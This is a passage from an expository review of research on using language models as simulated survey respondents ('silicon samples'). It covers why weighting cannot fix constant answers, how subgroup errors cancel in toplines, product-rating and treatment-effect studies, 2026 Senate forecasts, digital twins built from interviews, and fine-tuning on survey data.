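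The result shows that this kind of bias did not get noticeably worse between versions. It doesn't rule out much else, because prompts that exposed an older model's stereotypes may miss new ones, and the test doesn't cover race or the accuracy of advice. The test also relies on names, which, when placed in the system prompt, revealed the fewest differences between groups in Weeber and colleagues' comparison.

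### Why steady facts do not make a good simulated respondent

A model that gives every asker the same facts may still be useless for simulating a survey. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans in a survey say that human activity is the main cause of climate change. These numbers are invented. The table shows how often two imaginary models give that answer.

| | Democrat asks | Republican asks | Model answers as a Democrat | Model answers as a Republican |
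|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it should do | 100% | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 90% | 40% |

Model A is a reliable source of information, but its estimate for Republicans is 60 points too high. Model B simulates both parties perfectly but misinforms 60% of the Republicans who ask it a question. A good model has to inform users accurately, simulate groups accurately, and recognise which task a prompt calls for.

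None of the tests of advice, refusals or code in this section gave a model the same questions in both framings, so they can't show whether models that do well in one tend to do well in the other. The reasons for their results also often don't apply to simulated respondents. Names and earlier conversations may leave advice unchanged because the model doesn't infer the asker's demographics from them, whereas a survey profile usually states the person's race, age and party. Conversely, a model that exaggerates the views of simulated Republicans doesn't necessarily give real Republicans worse medical advice.

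## What surveys of model respondents can and cannot estimate

A researcher might use a silicon sample to estimate a survey's overall result, compare groups, relate people's traits to their opinions, predict the effect of a message or forecast an election. If the model's answers don't change with the profile, or change too much, some of these estimates will be badly wrong and others will be unaffected. Success at one use is therefore weak evidence of success at another.

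### Why weighting cannot fix an answer that never changes

Pollsters weight their samples. If young people are 10% of those who answered but 20% of the population, each young person's answer counts double. This improves the result only because young people answer differently from older ones. Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population and $m_g$ the share of its simulated members who say "yes". The topline is

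$$T = \sum_g w_g\,m_g$$

If the model gives the same answer $m$ under every profile, then

$$T = \sum_g w_g\,m = m\sum_g w_g = m$$

because the shares add up to 1. The researcher could draw the profiles from a national census or from a single retirement home and get the same topline. Such a sample is representative in name only. Argyle and colleagues' correction for the model's skewed mix of backgrounds works only as far as the answers depend on those backgrounds.

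If the constant answer $m$ happens to be right, the profiles contributed nothing, and the researcher could have asked the model once for the national percentage.

### How a correct topline can hide wrong groups

In this invented survey, two faulty models both get the national result exactly right. Model A ignores the profile, and Model B exaggerates the differences between parties.

| | Share of the nation | Share of one state | People saying "yes" | Model A | Model B |
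|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 20% | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| Independents | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Republicans | 40% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| National topline | | | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| State topline | | | 42% | 50% | 32% |

Model B's estimates are 25 points too high for Democrats and 25 points too low for Republicans. These errors cancel nationally because the parties are the same size, but they don't fully cancel in the more Republican state.

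In general, suppose the model's average for the nation is $c$, the real result is $P$, and the model stretches every group's difference from the average by a factor $k$. If $p_g$ is the real share of group $g$ that says "yes", the model gives

$$m_g = c + k\,(p_g - P)$$

Weighting these answers by the national shares gives a topline of $c$, whatever $k$ is, so a correct topline doesn't show how well the model represents groups. For another population, whose real result is $P'$, the model's topline is $c + k(P' - P)$. The state's real difference is eight points, but Model A, with a $k$ of 0, estimates no difference, and Model B, with a $k$ of 2.25, estimates 18 points.

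The same factor determines what happens to the other uses:

| Use | Profile ignored ($k = 0$) | Differences doubled ($k = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Topline for the reference population | Can be right | Can be right |
| Change in the topline when the mix of people changes | None | Twice the real change |
| Subgroup estimate | Every group gets the same figure | Twice as far from the average |
| Link between a trait and an opinion | None | Twice as strong |
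| Average effect of a treatment | Can be right | Can be right |
| Difference between groups in that effect | None | Twice as large |

A forecast belongs in the first two rows because it needs both an accurate average and an accurate response to changes in who turns out to vote. Actual models are less regular than this. They exaggerate some differences, understate others and reverse a few.

Errors also cancel in practice. The digital twins that Morris and colleagues tested were off by 6.6 points on the topline, but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. If all the errors had been in the same direction, the topline would have been off by at least 10.4 points. Some of the contrast may be sampling error in the human figures, which is larger for a single party than for everyone. These twins pulled every party towards an even split, which is the opposite of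 Model B's error, so the topline can be tolerable with either kind of error.

Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people barely reduced the error, from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Random variation among 500 answers contributes at most about 2.2 points of error. Because squared errors add, eliminating that variation would reduce a 6.7-point error by only about a third of a point.

### Picking out a group from simulated answers

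In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested the same simulated answers for several uses. They took 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the profiles of about 100 respondents per question. Each model either picked one answer for the person or gave a probability for every option.

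The models estimated toplines most accurately. Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. On the American questions, the divergence was between 0.011 and 0.023 when the models stated probabilities and between 0.056 and 0.090 when they picked single answers. Stated probabilities were also more accurate on the World Values Survey, although Llama 3.1 8B failed to give usable probabilities 85% of the time.

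The baseline for predicting individuals' answers was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The table was right for 58.9% of American respondents, exactly as often as the best model. On the World Values Survey, it was right for about 39%, while the models were right for between 17% and 28%. This shows that the models' answers carried no information about individuals beyond what their demographics imply. The table still isn't a practical alternative to a model, because building it takes thousands of human answers to the question the researcher wants to ask, and a researcher who has those answers rarely needs a simulation.

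Marketers and campaigns often want to know which group feels most strongly about something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got this group wrong in 50% of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The gap between its highest and lowest groups was typically 2.3 times the human gap in the American data and 2.5 times in the international data. In 28% of the international comparisons, its groups differed by at least 25 points where real groups differed by 10 or less. A company that relied on one of those comparisons could tailor its product to a difference that is small or nonexistent among real people.

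These figures are probably too high. Chen and colleagues calculated the human gaps from the full surveys but the simulated ones from about 100 people per question, and small groups produce large gaps by chance. If seven groups of 14 people all had the same 50% chance of saying "yes", the highest and lowest group "yes" rates would still differ by about 36 percentage points on average. Reducing the human data to the same size would have made the comparison fair.

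But chance can't explain the most extreme results. Americans' political views account for about 1.5% of the variance in their confidence in banks, but for up to 67% in the simulated answers. Seven groups of that size would account for about 6% of the variance by chance.

Model respondents also distort the links between opinions. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 simulate each of 2,012 respondents in Singapore 30 times, answering questions on immigration and ethics. The averages were moderately close to the human ones, but the opinions varied too little, and the pattern of which answers tended to go together bore little resemblance to the pattern among real people. A market researcher who looks for clusters of customers in such data will find the model's clusters rather than those of real customers. More varied prompts can make the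 answers more varied, but a German market research institute's guidelines, NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM*, points out that the researcher has then chosen the variety in advance and will miss whatever nobody thought to include.

### Stable results that are wrong

Lam and colleagues' 60,360 simulated respondents cost about $302 when the model answered all the questions in one prompt, which did at least as well as asking in smaller pieces. With a sample that large, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.2 points for a share of 50%. That number describes how much the result would change if the same model ran again. It says nothing about the distance to what people think, because the average squared error of an estimate has two parts:

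$$\text{squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Repeating a simulation reveals only the variance. A model stuck on one answer would reproduce its results perfectly.

Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr measured the two parts separately in a survey about plant-based meat alternatives. They ran the survey in three weekly waves, each with a new human sample, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They then checked how many results held up from one wave to the next. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research network's blog, summarises the study.

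| How the sample arose | Consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| All respondents generated from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of people first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| Human respondents | 0.87 |

The most elaborate procedure was nearly as repeatable as a human survey, but average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in almost every synthetic condition. The better procedures improved agreement far less than they improved consistency. Product perceptions and relationships between variables, the results a marketer would pay for, were less stable than demographics and broad preferences. A supplier that advertises repeatability has shown that its results have low variance, but it has not measured their bias.

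### Product rankings with and without profiles

The strongest commercial evidence for silicon samples comes from tests of personal care products. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the consultancy PyMC Labs and of Colgate-Palmolive, uses 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy a new product, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product descriptions along with the respondents' profiles.

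When the models had to give a number, they nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues then had the models write a sentence about whether they would buy the product. A separate program converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with reference sentences for the five ratings. A rating received more probability the more closely its reference sentence matched the model's sentence.

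They judged the results in two ways. One score is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative human and simulated distributions. The other concerns which products people liked more. Even two halves of the same human sample don't agree perfectly on that, so the score divides the model's correlation with people by the correlation people achieve with one another:

$$\rho = \frac{E[R_{\text{people, model}}]}{E[R_{\text{people, people}}]}$$

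| Model and method | Match of distributions | Ranking score $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct number | 0.26 | about 80% |
| GPT-4o, written answer | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct number | 0.39 | about 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written answer | 0.80 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written answer, no profile | 0.91 | 50% |

Removing the profiles made the model's distributions match the human ones more closely. The average rating and its spread across products were the same as in the human data. But removing the profiles also lost nearly half the information about which products people preferred. A company that checked only the distributions would have dropped the profiles and ended up with a worse guide to its products.

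Maier and colleagues think a model without a persona likes everything and pays too little attention to the product. The formula for a changing population suggests another possible reason why profiles improved the model's predictions. Each product had its own panel of 150 to 400 people, and both real and simulated respondents with money problems were less keen to buy. If some panels contained more such people, the profiles would have helped the model predict those panels' scores without improving its judgment of the products. Testing every product with the same set of profiles would show how much of the gain came from differences between panels.

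The models also beat a baseline built from human answers, which they failed to do in Chen and colleagues' study. The baseline in that study was a lookup table of real answers to the same question. Here it was a conventional classifier trained on the human answers from half the surveys. The classifier scored 65% on ranking the remaining products, while GPT-4o scored 88% without seeing any human answers. The products were new to the classifier, which knew only their general features, whereas a language model can use the full description. A silicon sample seems most useful when no human answers exist yet and the question is which option people will like better.

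The result covers stated intentions to buy, not actual purchases, for one product category in one country. Models reproduced differences by age and income fairly well but did less well on sex and region, which had little effect on people's answers.

### Effects of an experimental treatment

An experiment estimates the difference between conditions, so any error common to both cancels out. Suppose a message raises people's support for a policy from 40% to 45%, and a model's simulated support rises from 60% to 65%. The model overestimates support by 20 points in both conditions but gets the message's 5-point effect exactly right. A model that estimates overall support poorly might therefore still predict experimental results well, and one that ignores demographic profiles might still get the average effect right.

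In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in each condition of 70 survey experiments on representative American samples. The experiments included 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as people's pooled forecasts did. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain it. On 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once, the correlation was lower but still similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

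The predicted effects were systematically too large, which a correlation doesn't show. This is tolerable when a team is choosing the best of several messages, but not when it is deciding whether a message is worth its cost. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found in *Forecasting Social Science* that human forecasters also overestimate effects on average.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used a stricter test, taking preregistered studies whose results came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The forecasts covered 889 effects from 39 papers. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, or about 2.7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with an even split. It did substantially better than forecasting no effect every time. Its mean squared error was 0.0218, which is a root-mean-square error of 0.15 standard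 deviations, so a minority of forecasts missed by much more than the median.

Vivalt's models forecast each effect directly from the study's plan, without simulating respondents. Her result therefore shows that models can predict experimental results fairly well, but it doesn't show whether simulating a thousand respondent profiles would improve those predictions.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, against 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of the messages' effects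 were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The regressions had the advantage of human data, so the paper's result about how researchers choose a prompt is more important.

A researcher without experimental results would pick the prompt whose answers look most human. Li and Ji picked one this way, comparing the model's answers only with those of people who had seen no message. The chosen prompt, which included examples of similar respondents' answers, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of what people would do for the environment, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. A prompt that had the model reason from a psychological theory made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of nine cases, though the individual answers it produced were not consistently more realistic.

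The models' answers also overstated the link between people's beliefs and actions. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 among people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers under the ordinary prompt. In a survey of model respondents, a message that changes beliefs will therefore appear to change behaviour as well.

These findings are compatible with the *Nature* study. That study concerns which effects are larger than others, mostly within American survey experiments, whereas Li and Ji measured the size of effects, including effects on behaviour, across many countries. Differences in effect between groups are probably even harder to estimate. In the replications by Cui, Li and Zhou, GPT-4 reproduced most of the main effects but, according to *The AI interviewer*, only 47% of the interactions. An interaction occurs when one factor changes the effect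 of another, such as when a message works better on women than on men.

### Fourteen Senate races

Election forecasts test a model against results that could not have been in its training data. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns froze their forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in simulated ones doing badly, but it published its method, and anyone can check the forecasts against the results.

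For each state, the team drew 1,000 profiles from a detailed breakdown of the electorate, adjusted to match the 2024 election, and had GPT-6-sol estimate how each person would vote. The table compares these estimates with polling averages from the same day. Errors are in the margin between the two parties, so an 8-point error means each candidate's share is off by about 4 points.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
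|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The third row follows from the first two, because the squared error is the squared lean plus the squared remainder. About two-thirds of the polls' advantage in squared error came from their smaller lean. A gap of this size could be luck, because there were only 14 races and they all moved the same way on the same day. The two methods also differ by just one race in the number of winners they predicted correctly. Some of the simulated voters' closeness to the polls probably comes from the 2024 results built into the profiles rather than from the model.

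Polls also improve as the vote approaches. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared final polls in six toss-up races and found average errors from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. These polls covered different races at a later date than Verasight's, so the errors aren't directly comparable, but they show how much accuracy a good pollster gains by polling again closer to the vote.

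The simulated groups differed in the right directions (a correlation of 0.79 with a large survey of voters), but the differences were too small. In many other tests, models exaggerated such differences. One likely reason for the contrast is that Verasight used probabilities for each voter, which avoids the exaggeration caused by forcing a single choice. The largest errors were for young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are the hardest to infer from a profile and whose opinions a campaign most needs to learn.

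### Replacement, pilot, forecast or no evidence

Cameron Fink and Ned Koh, the founders of Aaru, hold that simulated respondents can replace real ones. Fink has called them faster and cheaper than polls "and still more accurate", according to *AI polls are fake polls* (2026), an article in Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin. The claims about speed and cost are safe, but the article found no case in which Aaru had beaten polls with a prediction made beforehand. On the eve of the 2024 presidential election, Aaru had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. These misses are only weak evidence against Aaru's method, since it gave her a 50.5% chance of winning overall and Silver's own model gave her 48.2%. Fink defended the result as within the margin of error, but a margin of error for simulated respondents measures only variance, not bias.

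Ben Warner, co-founder of the rival firm Electric Twin, makes a more modest case. He says polls and simulations are different tools, and doubts that a simulation would beat asking people how they will vote. He also argues that academics' failures don't prove that a well-funded company must fail, and points to his firm's practice of averaging predictions from several models and prompts. The argument is logically sound, but outsiders can't examine the private systems in question. In Verasight's public system, Morris and colleagues found no benefit from combining models or from adding live news, which Aaru relies on.

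Many marketing researchers would use silicon samples as cheap pilots. *Using large language models to generate silicon samples* (Sarstedt, 2024) reviewed comparisons with human data, found that results varied widely between subjects, and concluded that silicon samples were most promising in the early stages of research. A misleading pilot does little harm if people later answer the same question. The risk is greater when the pilot decides which ideas people ever see, because nobody will discover that a discarded product would have sold. The Colgate results give some support to this kind of screening for personal care products, provided the prompts contain profiles.

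Some pollsters reject the method outright. "I don't think it's research," the Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin, because it amounts to asking a machine to repeat what you already believe. Natalie Jackson of the polling firm GQR Insights pointed to people in Arizona and Nevada who voted in 2024 for both Donald Trump and wider abortion rights. A model that gives each party's supporters the standard set of opinions would have produced too few of these voters. Vivalt's results count against the strongest form of this view, because her models' forecasts of unpublished results were better than simple guesses and so contained real information.

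The computer scientist Ben Recht distinguishes prediction from measurement. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), he calls language models excellent at prediction and sees nothing wrong with forecasting an election without talking to anyone, since the vote count will show whether the forecast was right. An opinion poll is meant to measure what people think now, and no later event will show whether it did. The claim to measure opinion is hard to justify for human surveys too, and Recht asks why an online panel should count as the truth when it disagrees with a simulation. The best available answer is that the panel's members are at least some of the people in question. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Greenwood (2026) also accepts that simulated respondents may make useful predictions but denies that they resemble people.

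This difference matters in practice when opinions change. Silver gives the example of young Black men who voted for Trump, whom pollsters struggle to reach. A model can estimate their views reasonably well from past data, as his election forecasts do, but if they change their minds this month, the only way to find out is to ask them. Silver concludes that cheaper modelling makes original interviews more valuable.

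## Fuller profiles, training on survey answers and correction with human data

Most attempts to fix silicon samples add human data. Researchers can put a person's earlier answers into the prompt, train the model on survey results, or use a small human sample to correct the model's estimate. They can also ask the model for a distribution of answers instead of a single answer, which needs no human data. These methods address different errors, so one that improves the overall survey estimate may do little for predictions about individuals.

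### How researchers build a digital twin

Digital twins like those in Pew's experiment need a lot of data on each person they simulate. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes Twin-2K-500, a public dataset made for this purpose. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over three sessions. Besides demographics, the questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and risk, and which products people would buy at which price. In a fourth session, they answered 88 of the questions again, which showed how consistent their answers were. Each person spent almost two and a half hours and earned $37.

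Building the twin usually doesn't involve training the model. Researchers paste one person's questions and answers into the prompt (about 128,000 characters in this case), add a new question, and have the model predict how that person would answer. Earlier answers can distinguish people who share a demographic profile, such as two 50-year-old Christian women with the same education and party. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that adding more demographic attributes can lower the model's agreement with people, so researchers hope that earlier answers will improve it instead.

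In early tests, the twins' accuracy was about 72%, which is 88% of the consistency people showed between sessions. Those tests didn't measure how accurate the same model would have been with demographics alone.

### The Funhouse Mirrors studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same people back for 19 new studies and preregistered each one, publishing the plan before collecting the data. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as people's willingness to share a news article or their views on hiring by algorithm. The 1,784 participants answered the questions themselves, and GPT-4.1 answered them as each person's twin.

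The accuracy score depends on how far the twin's answer is from the person's:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{|y_{\text{twin}}-y_{\text{person}}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. The correlation instead measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
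|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1, no profile | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1, 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1, all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers score. The hundreds of earlier answers raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over demographics, a difference that chance could explain. They did raise the correlation, but only to 0.20, which accounts for 4% of the variance in people's answers.

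Correlation can rise without accuracy improving. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, and one given full profiles might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the model with full profiles ranks the two people correctly.

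The twins' averages were also off by 0.35 standard deviations on average. By the usual formula for sampling error, an average from eight to ten randomly chosen people would be about as accurate. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no profile (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real person's answers (0.252).

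Even an ideal guesser would show the narrow spread and the closeness to the generic answer that Peng and colleagues treat as signs that the twins capture too little of the individual. If the available information explains a share $R^2$ of the variance $\sigma^2$ in people's answers, the best guesses have a variance of only $R^2\sigma^2$, which is also their average squared distance from the overall mean. Their average squared distance from people's real answers is $(1-R^2)\sigma^2$, so they are closer on average to the generic answer than to the real ones when the information explains less than half of the variance. The narrow spread is still a defect for a researcher who wants a realistic sample, but part of the cause is that the model guesses each person's answer instead of drawing one from the range that person might give.

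Other failures can't be explained this way. The twins answered questions with a right answer almost perfectly. They were less accurate at imitating people with less education and lower incomes. In a classic experiment on defaults, the twins strongly favoured whichever option was preselected, as people do, but they showed no such preference in a new experiment on the same subject. The model had probably learned the published result, so twins that reproduce a well-known experiment may still fail on a new one.

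Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models. The highest correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

### Respondents built from interviews

The best-known twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which built them from interviews. (Joon Sung Park, who led this work, is not the Park of the trolley experiment.) An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The model received a person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, before answering for them.

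According to Toubia and colleagues, these respondents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey in 2024 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, a model at that level matches 68% of them. The work led to the start-up Simile, which raised $100 million in February 2026. Three of the paper's authors co-founded the company, though they designed the study and collected the data before it existed.

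Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and compared several kinds of profile. The survey profiles left out the answers the model had to predict.

| Source of the answer | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
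| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographics, a leading model of 2026 did hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the model's performance with demographics alone and people's consistency in their own answers. Randomly removing 80% of the interview transcript kept about three-quarters of the interview's gain, so a much shorter interview might be enough.

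The fuller profiles also made the sample as a whole more realistic. With demographic profiles, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 0.70 times that of the human answers, and with both kinds of fuller information it was 0.87 times. The average correlation between attitudes fell from 0.36 to 0.21, closer to the 0.12 found among people.

Simulated experimental effects remained far too large even with fuller profiles. Across five experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times the human effect with demographic profiles and 4.9 times with the fullest profiles. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a researcher who planned a study from an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

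In five economic games played for real money, fuller profiles didn't make the predictions more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money, perhaps because what people say about themselves in an interview doesn't show how they act when money is at stake.

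### Past answers and attitudes to retirement

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) tested fuller profiles on a less political subject. They used a European survey of people aged 50 and over and simulated respondents from France, Germany and Spain with Qwen3 14B, a small open model. In one version, the model received seven demographic details about each person. In the other, it also received what the researchers call survey anchors, the person's answers to about 175 questions on health, work, money and family.

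Across 15 questions and 5,461 people, the average total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.42 to 0.28. This means that, on average, 28% of the simulated answers would still have to move to a different option to match the human distribution. The anchors clearly helped on 12 questions and made little or no difference, or did slight harm, on the other three.

The improvement was easy to see on a question about working full-time after age 63, which most people thought either very likely or very unlikely. The demographic version put too many answers in the middle, while the anchored version reproduced the two clusters. The correlation with individuals' answers rose from 0.08 to 0.28.

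Another question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. With demographics alone, nearly every simulated respondent gave the correct answer, €2,420, although many real people got it wrong or said they didn't know. Anchors reduced the distance between simulated and real answers from 0.58 to 0.37. An insurer that relied on either set of simulated answers would overestimate how well its customers understand compound interest.

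Garzón and colleagues also repeated an American study of how retirement saving relates to financial knowledge, risk tolerance and thinking about the future. Both versions reproduced the link between saving and each trait. Only the anchored version reproduced the finding that the traits also work in combination, and it still got the size or direction of some effects wrong.

The test somewhat favored the anchors, because the researchers removed only the question the model had to predict and left closely related ones in the prompt. For example, it is easier to predict how someone rates their health when the prompt already includes their answers to other questions about it.

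### Why fuller profiles help in some studies and not in others

How closely the background information relates to the new question seems to explain much of the difference between the studies. Peng and colleagues wrote new studies on subjects that the earlier answers often didn't cover, and the gains were small. The gains were much larger when researchers tested models on held-back questions from the same survey.

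*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) is a clear example of the large gains. The study used three open models to build twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, with up to 766 answers per person. Replacing the demographic profile with the full history raised accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points and the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.51. The models were small, so a stronger model can't explain why the gains exceeded those of Peng and colleagues. But Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the 183 test questions at random from the same survey, so the twins' histories covered the same subjects.

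In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) had models predict people's answers to personality questionnaires. Models given only the profile information most relevant to personality did nearly as well as models given the full profile, and occasionally better. A researcher who plans to ask about retirement should therefore collect background answers about money and work before adding hundreds on other subjects.

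Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 questions and had them predict the voter's answers to 14 others, each related to at least one of the 28. The best model matched 52.1% of answers, only 5.5 percentage points more than always choosing the most common answer (46.6%). A random forest, a conventional statistical model, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents' answers to the same questions.

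The language models were most accurate on questions where party loyalty nearly determines the answer, such as which party would most improve welfare (67%). On Taiwan's central political issue, whether it should move towards independence or unification with China, they matched only 23% of answers on an 11-point scale, while the random forest matched 56%. General knowledge of politics was evidently a poor substitute for data on how Taiwanese voters answer that question.

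Twins also exist only for people who have already answered a long survey. To simulate the whole country, Morris and colleagues started from census records, which don't include political views, and used a statistical model to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote. This step alone produced errors of about 3.6 points in the totals for those traits.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, which changes the model itself and not just the prompt. For surveys, an example can be a question, a description of a group, and the share of the group that gave each answer. If $q_k$ is the human share for option $k$ and $p_k$ is the model's probability, training reduces the loss

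$$L = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$$

The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. If people split 60 to 40, the loss is 0.67 for a model that also splits 60 to 40, 0.92 for one that splits 88 to 12, and 1.85 for one that splits 99 to 1. Training on this loss therefore works against the overconfidence that instruction tuning tends to produce.

Models trained on survey answers have shown encouraging results on questions they had not seen. Garzón and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a large set of surveys narrowed the gap between model and human answers by up to 46%, and the models also did well on surveys and groups that were not in the training data. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Kolluri and colleagues trained two small open models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments. On unseen studies, the trained models' answer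 distributions matched people's 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this doesn't show that a small trained model would beat a leading one today.

Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to predict individuals' answers. With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, training raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, above Claude Opus 5.5's 72.8%. The same model trained and tested with demographics alone reached only 62.2%. Training can teach a model how background relates to answers, but it can't add details missing from the profile. Orlikowski and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a model on people's ratings of texts.

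The trained Qwen model predicted new people's answers, but not answers to new questions, because its training data included other participants' answers to the test questions. A researcher who already has hundreds of answers to a question can calculate the overall results directly, so such a model is mainly useful for filling in answers for panel members who skipped the question. In the economic games, training didn't help tell people apart, since the model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

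A model trained on one kind of human behaviour may also do poorly on another. Centaur is a version of Llama fine-tuned on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. The twins that Peng and colleagues built with Centaur did worse than those built with GPT-4.1. This could be because Centaur started from a weaker model, or because the experiments it was trained on differ from the new questions.

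Fine-tuning can't easily help with a question about last week's news. Morris and colleagues point out that training the model on public reactions to a new event would require surveying people about it first.

### Asking for a whole distribution

A model that always picks its most likely answer may still be able to describe how answers vary, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Jang and colleagues. Researchers can ask such a model once for the percentages in the whole population, or ask for the probability of each answer from each simulated person and average the results. Averaging probabilities avoids counting a 60% chance of "yes" as a certain "yes".

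Özkan used Turkish survey data to compare stated distributions with ordinary simulated answers in three families of models. Stated distributions scored 7 to 10 points higher in every family, where the score is 100 minus the total variation distance in percentage points. But the spread of the answers went from too narrow to too wide, with the standard deviation rising from 0.40 to 0.56 times the human one to 1.26 to 1.37 times.

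Simply sharpening the distribution reduced the excess spread but also shifted the average, which lowered the score by four points. An adjustment that kept the average fixed reduced the spread to 1.11 times the human spread and raised the score by 2.1 points. Morris and colleagues' twins also relied on stated probabilities, and they pulled every party towards an even split. Asking for probabilities can therefore replace exaggerated party differences with understated ones.

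A good match may also come from memorized data. Özkan asked a model for the result of a past Turkish election and obtained a distribution only 0.05 away from the official one, while the survey respondents' own reports of how they had voted were 0.10 away. The result was public before the model's training ended, so the model could have reproduced it without simulating voters.

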